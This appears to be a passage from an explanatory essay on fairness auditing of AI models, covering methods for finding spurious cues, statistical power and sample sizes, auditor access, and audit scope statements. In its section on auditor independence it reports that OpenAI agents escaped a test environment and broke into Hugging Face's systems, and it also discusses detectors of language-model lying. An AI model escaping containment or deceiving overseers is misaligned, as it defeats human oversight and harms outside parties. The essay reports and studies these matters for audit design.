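In a classifier trained on ImageNet, this method linked "firemen" to fire trucks. To check the link, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. Accuracy fell from 100% on the first set to 5.3% on the second, and the classifier labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks, though none contained one. ResNet-50, which other researchers had trained separately, fell from 100% to 30.1% on the same pictures. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, and each model then took about two minutes. The example shows that ordinary testing can miss a very strong cue, but it is a selected case, so it does not show how many of the suggested cues matter.

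Language models can propose cues too. The system built by Arcuschin and colleagues generates suggestions from 30 applications per task, then tests them on hundreds or thousands. It found 52 biases across three tasks and seven models, at a cost of about $5,000, or $97 each. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. In five repeated runs on one model, the system found a gender bias every time but a preference for fluent English only four times. The system discards cues that the tested model openly cites, but a fairness auditor should keep them, because an openly stated reason can still be improper.

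*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) warns that using one strong model, GPT-4o, to find cues may have limited its collection to cues close to GPT-4o's training data. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which needs no task or labels, examines which pictures a vision-language model associates with a phrase. It found that one model linked smiling with "good person". Of 15 associations strong enough to check on a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction there. This is encouraging, but the check covered only the direction of associations that were already significant.

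An audit would also have to examine how a method ranks candidate cues. Seo and colleagues choose the keyword with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much a cue reveals about the label. With two classes of 500 images each, a cue that reveals the label completely would score 1 bit. A cue found in ten images, all from one class, scores 0.010 bits, while a cue found in 60% of one class and 40% of the other scores 0.029. The method would pick the more common cue, even though the rare one might decide the outcome for a small group of people.

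Weak cues are hard to find for a different reason. Li and colleagues, in *Let Samples Speak*, look for examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. In their simplest model, a cue matches the label with probability $\rho$ and is $B$ times as strong as the core feature. It pushes the exceptions across to the other class only if

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

When the cue matches the label 75% of the time, the method can detect it only if it is more than 1.41 times as strong as the core feature. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* tries to overcome this limit by splitting the examples in several models' representations, where the cue may be clearer, and then testing each split in the model being audited. The auditor still has to work out what the examples on each side of a split have in common.

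All these searches produce suspects, and the auditor has to confirm each one by changing that cue alone. With yes-or-no decisions, only the cases in which the decision flips are informative. If adding the cue turns $b$ rejections into approvals and $c$ approvals into rejections, McNemar's test uses

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Suppose adding a phrase to 1,000 applications produces 60 new approvals and 30 new rejections. The phrase raises the approval rate by three percentage points, and McNemar's test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But an auditor who tests 50 phrases needs a statistic of about 10.8 for each one to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, so this result would not be significant.

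Edits meant to change one cue often change something else as well. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, a quality check rejected 42% of the suggested cues for this reason. An auditor who skips that check may blame the wrong feature for a bias.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a company recommends 58% of one group and 46.4% of another, so that the impact ratio is exactly 0.8. Auditors usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

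$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the selection rates. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve, and are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2436 + 0.2487)}{0.116^2} \approx 287$$

or roughly 290 people per group. The table shows what happens with other numbers.

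| People per group | Chance of detecting 58% against 46.4% | Smallest gap the test would detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 33 points |
| 100 | 38% | 19 points |
| 290 | 80% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 6 points |

With 30 people per group, an auditor would miss this disparity about six times out of seven. Adding people only to the larger group helps little, since comparing 30 people from the disadvantaged group with an unlimited number from the other still gives only about 25% power. Testing more groups makes the problem worse because the auditor needs a stricter significance threshold. With 20 comparisons, 80% power requires about 550 people per group.

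Even these figures are optimistic for the four-fifths rule, because they are for detecting any difference between the rates. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 only about half the time, however large the sample. In the pymetrics analysis, a serious disparity could easily have gone undetected in a position with just over the minimum of 30 applicants.

Real audits often have too few people in some groups. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested clinical risk models, divided its patients into 78 groups. The median group had 308 people, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. True positive rates use only the patients who have the condition, so the samples for those rates were even smaller.

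*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it has a 6.25% chance of rejecting all four members of a group by luck, so even total rejection would not be significant at the 5% level. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for certifying disparities detected a planted 15-point gap in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five.

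A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of fairness when the group is small. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's paper about its own health-insurance software, treats comparisons with less than 80% power as inconclusive. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends the same, and suggests collecting more data or combining similar groups. If neither is possible, the auditor can examine how the system works, which features it uses, and whether any of them connects group membership to the decision.

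An auditor who pays for each query may prefer to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested this approach with a maximum allowed gap of five points. When the true gap in selection rates was 17.2 points, an auditor who saw only the model's decisions needed 191 queries on average. When the gap was 9.2 points, the average was 2,349, and a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict. In the test of true positive rates on the Adult data, where the gap was 7.5 points, 80% of audits ended without one. So a legal or company limit is hardest to enforce against models that exceed it slightly.

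### What auditors can see, and who pays them

According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a gap in selection rates depends only on a model's outputs, so a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users could estimate it by sending inputs and recording the decisions. To compare error rates, they would also need to know the true outcomes.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much further access improves an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors, and varied how much of a model these networks had access to and how many queries they could send. The first task was to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. For the larger auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internal layers reduced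 it by only 1 to 3.

Internal access was much more useful for catching a dishonest company. In another experiment, the company answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditing networks that saw only the decisions scored 0.5, no better than guessing. With access to every layer, the average score rose to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The models in both experiments were tiny, with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to large systems. But the reason for the difference probably will. An auditor can calculate a gap from outputs alone if the outputs are genuine.

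Even with access to a model's internals, an auditor should not assume that a detector built for one kind of concealment will find another. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying. With full access to the model, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor needs deployment records to find out who applied, which cut-off the company used, how often staff overruled the model, and what happened to people afterwards. The model's answers and weights don't show any of this. Such records exposed the disparities at pymetrics. Different auditors tend to see different parts of a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

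Records may also lack the attribute that matters, as many of those at pymetrics did. An auditor can guess a person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size, and the guesses are right 80% of the time, regardless of the decision. The measured rates are

$$0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44\%$$

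so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it, here by dividing by 0.6, but errors are rarely so regular. Swapping names on applications requires no demographic records at all, but it would have revealed nothing at pymetrics, whose models saw only game results.

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to please that company. The pymetrics audit had safeguards against that pressure, but its auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, so a company can limit what an audit examines without influencing its results. Goyal and colleagues describe a more restricted investigation from outside the field of fairness. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's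 offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company a fee, which would make it harder for the company to reward a favourable result. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well. An auditor also needs the right to publish which data requests the company refused, because readers otherwise cannot tell a problem the auditor ruled out from one it could not investigate.

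### What an incomplete audit can claim

No audit can test every group or be sure of finding every spurious cue, and the model, its users and their circumstances change afterwards. Critics could argue that an incomplete audit is worse than none, since a company can present it as proof of fairness and use it to deflect complaints.

That danger comes from claiming more than the audit found. An audit that checks the most serious harms first can still prevent many of them, and if the auditor states clearly what was covered, other people will know where to look next. Deciding which harms are most serious takes judgement. Suppose a lender expects applications from 50,000 women and 400 disabled people. A two-point gap in refusal rates would mean 1,000 additional refusals for the women, while a 20-point gap would mean 80 for the disabled applicants. The gap for women causes more refusals, but the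 added risk to each disabled applicant is ten times as large. The auditor should publish the ranking and the reasons for it, so that people who disagree can say why.

A scope statement for a fictional loan model might read as follows.

> This audit covers version 3 of Harbour Lending's model for personal loans of up to £10,000, which approves about 58% of applicants. The auditors treated refusing people who would have repaid as the most serious harm, followed by lending to people who could not afford the loan. They analysed 6,000 applications from April to September 2026, using the lender's actual cut-off. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in approval rates of 4 points between men and women, or 5 points between people over and under 60. Evidence about the most serious harm is limited because it comes from only 300 people, half of them women, whom the model had refused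 and the lender approved at random. This sample could reliably reveal only a difference of about 15 points in how often refused men and women would have repaid. Only 30 applicants reported a disability, so the auditors could easily have missed a gap of less than 24 points for this group, and they regard the question as unresolved. The lender does not record ethnicity or religion, so the auditors changed names and religious details on 1,000 applications but could not compare approval rates among real applicants. They also tested 50 other cues suggested by a language model, but the lending model may use others. The lender paid a fixed fee in advance and could not edit this report. It gave the auditors decisions and application records but refused access to the model's weights. These findings expire after 12 months, or as soon as the lender changes the model or the cut-off. They do not show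 that the model is fair to groups, or in ways, that this statement does not mention.
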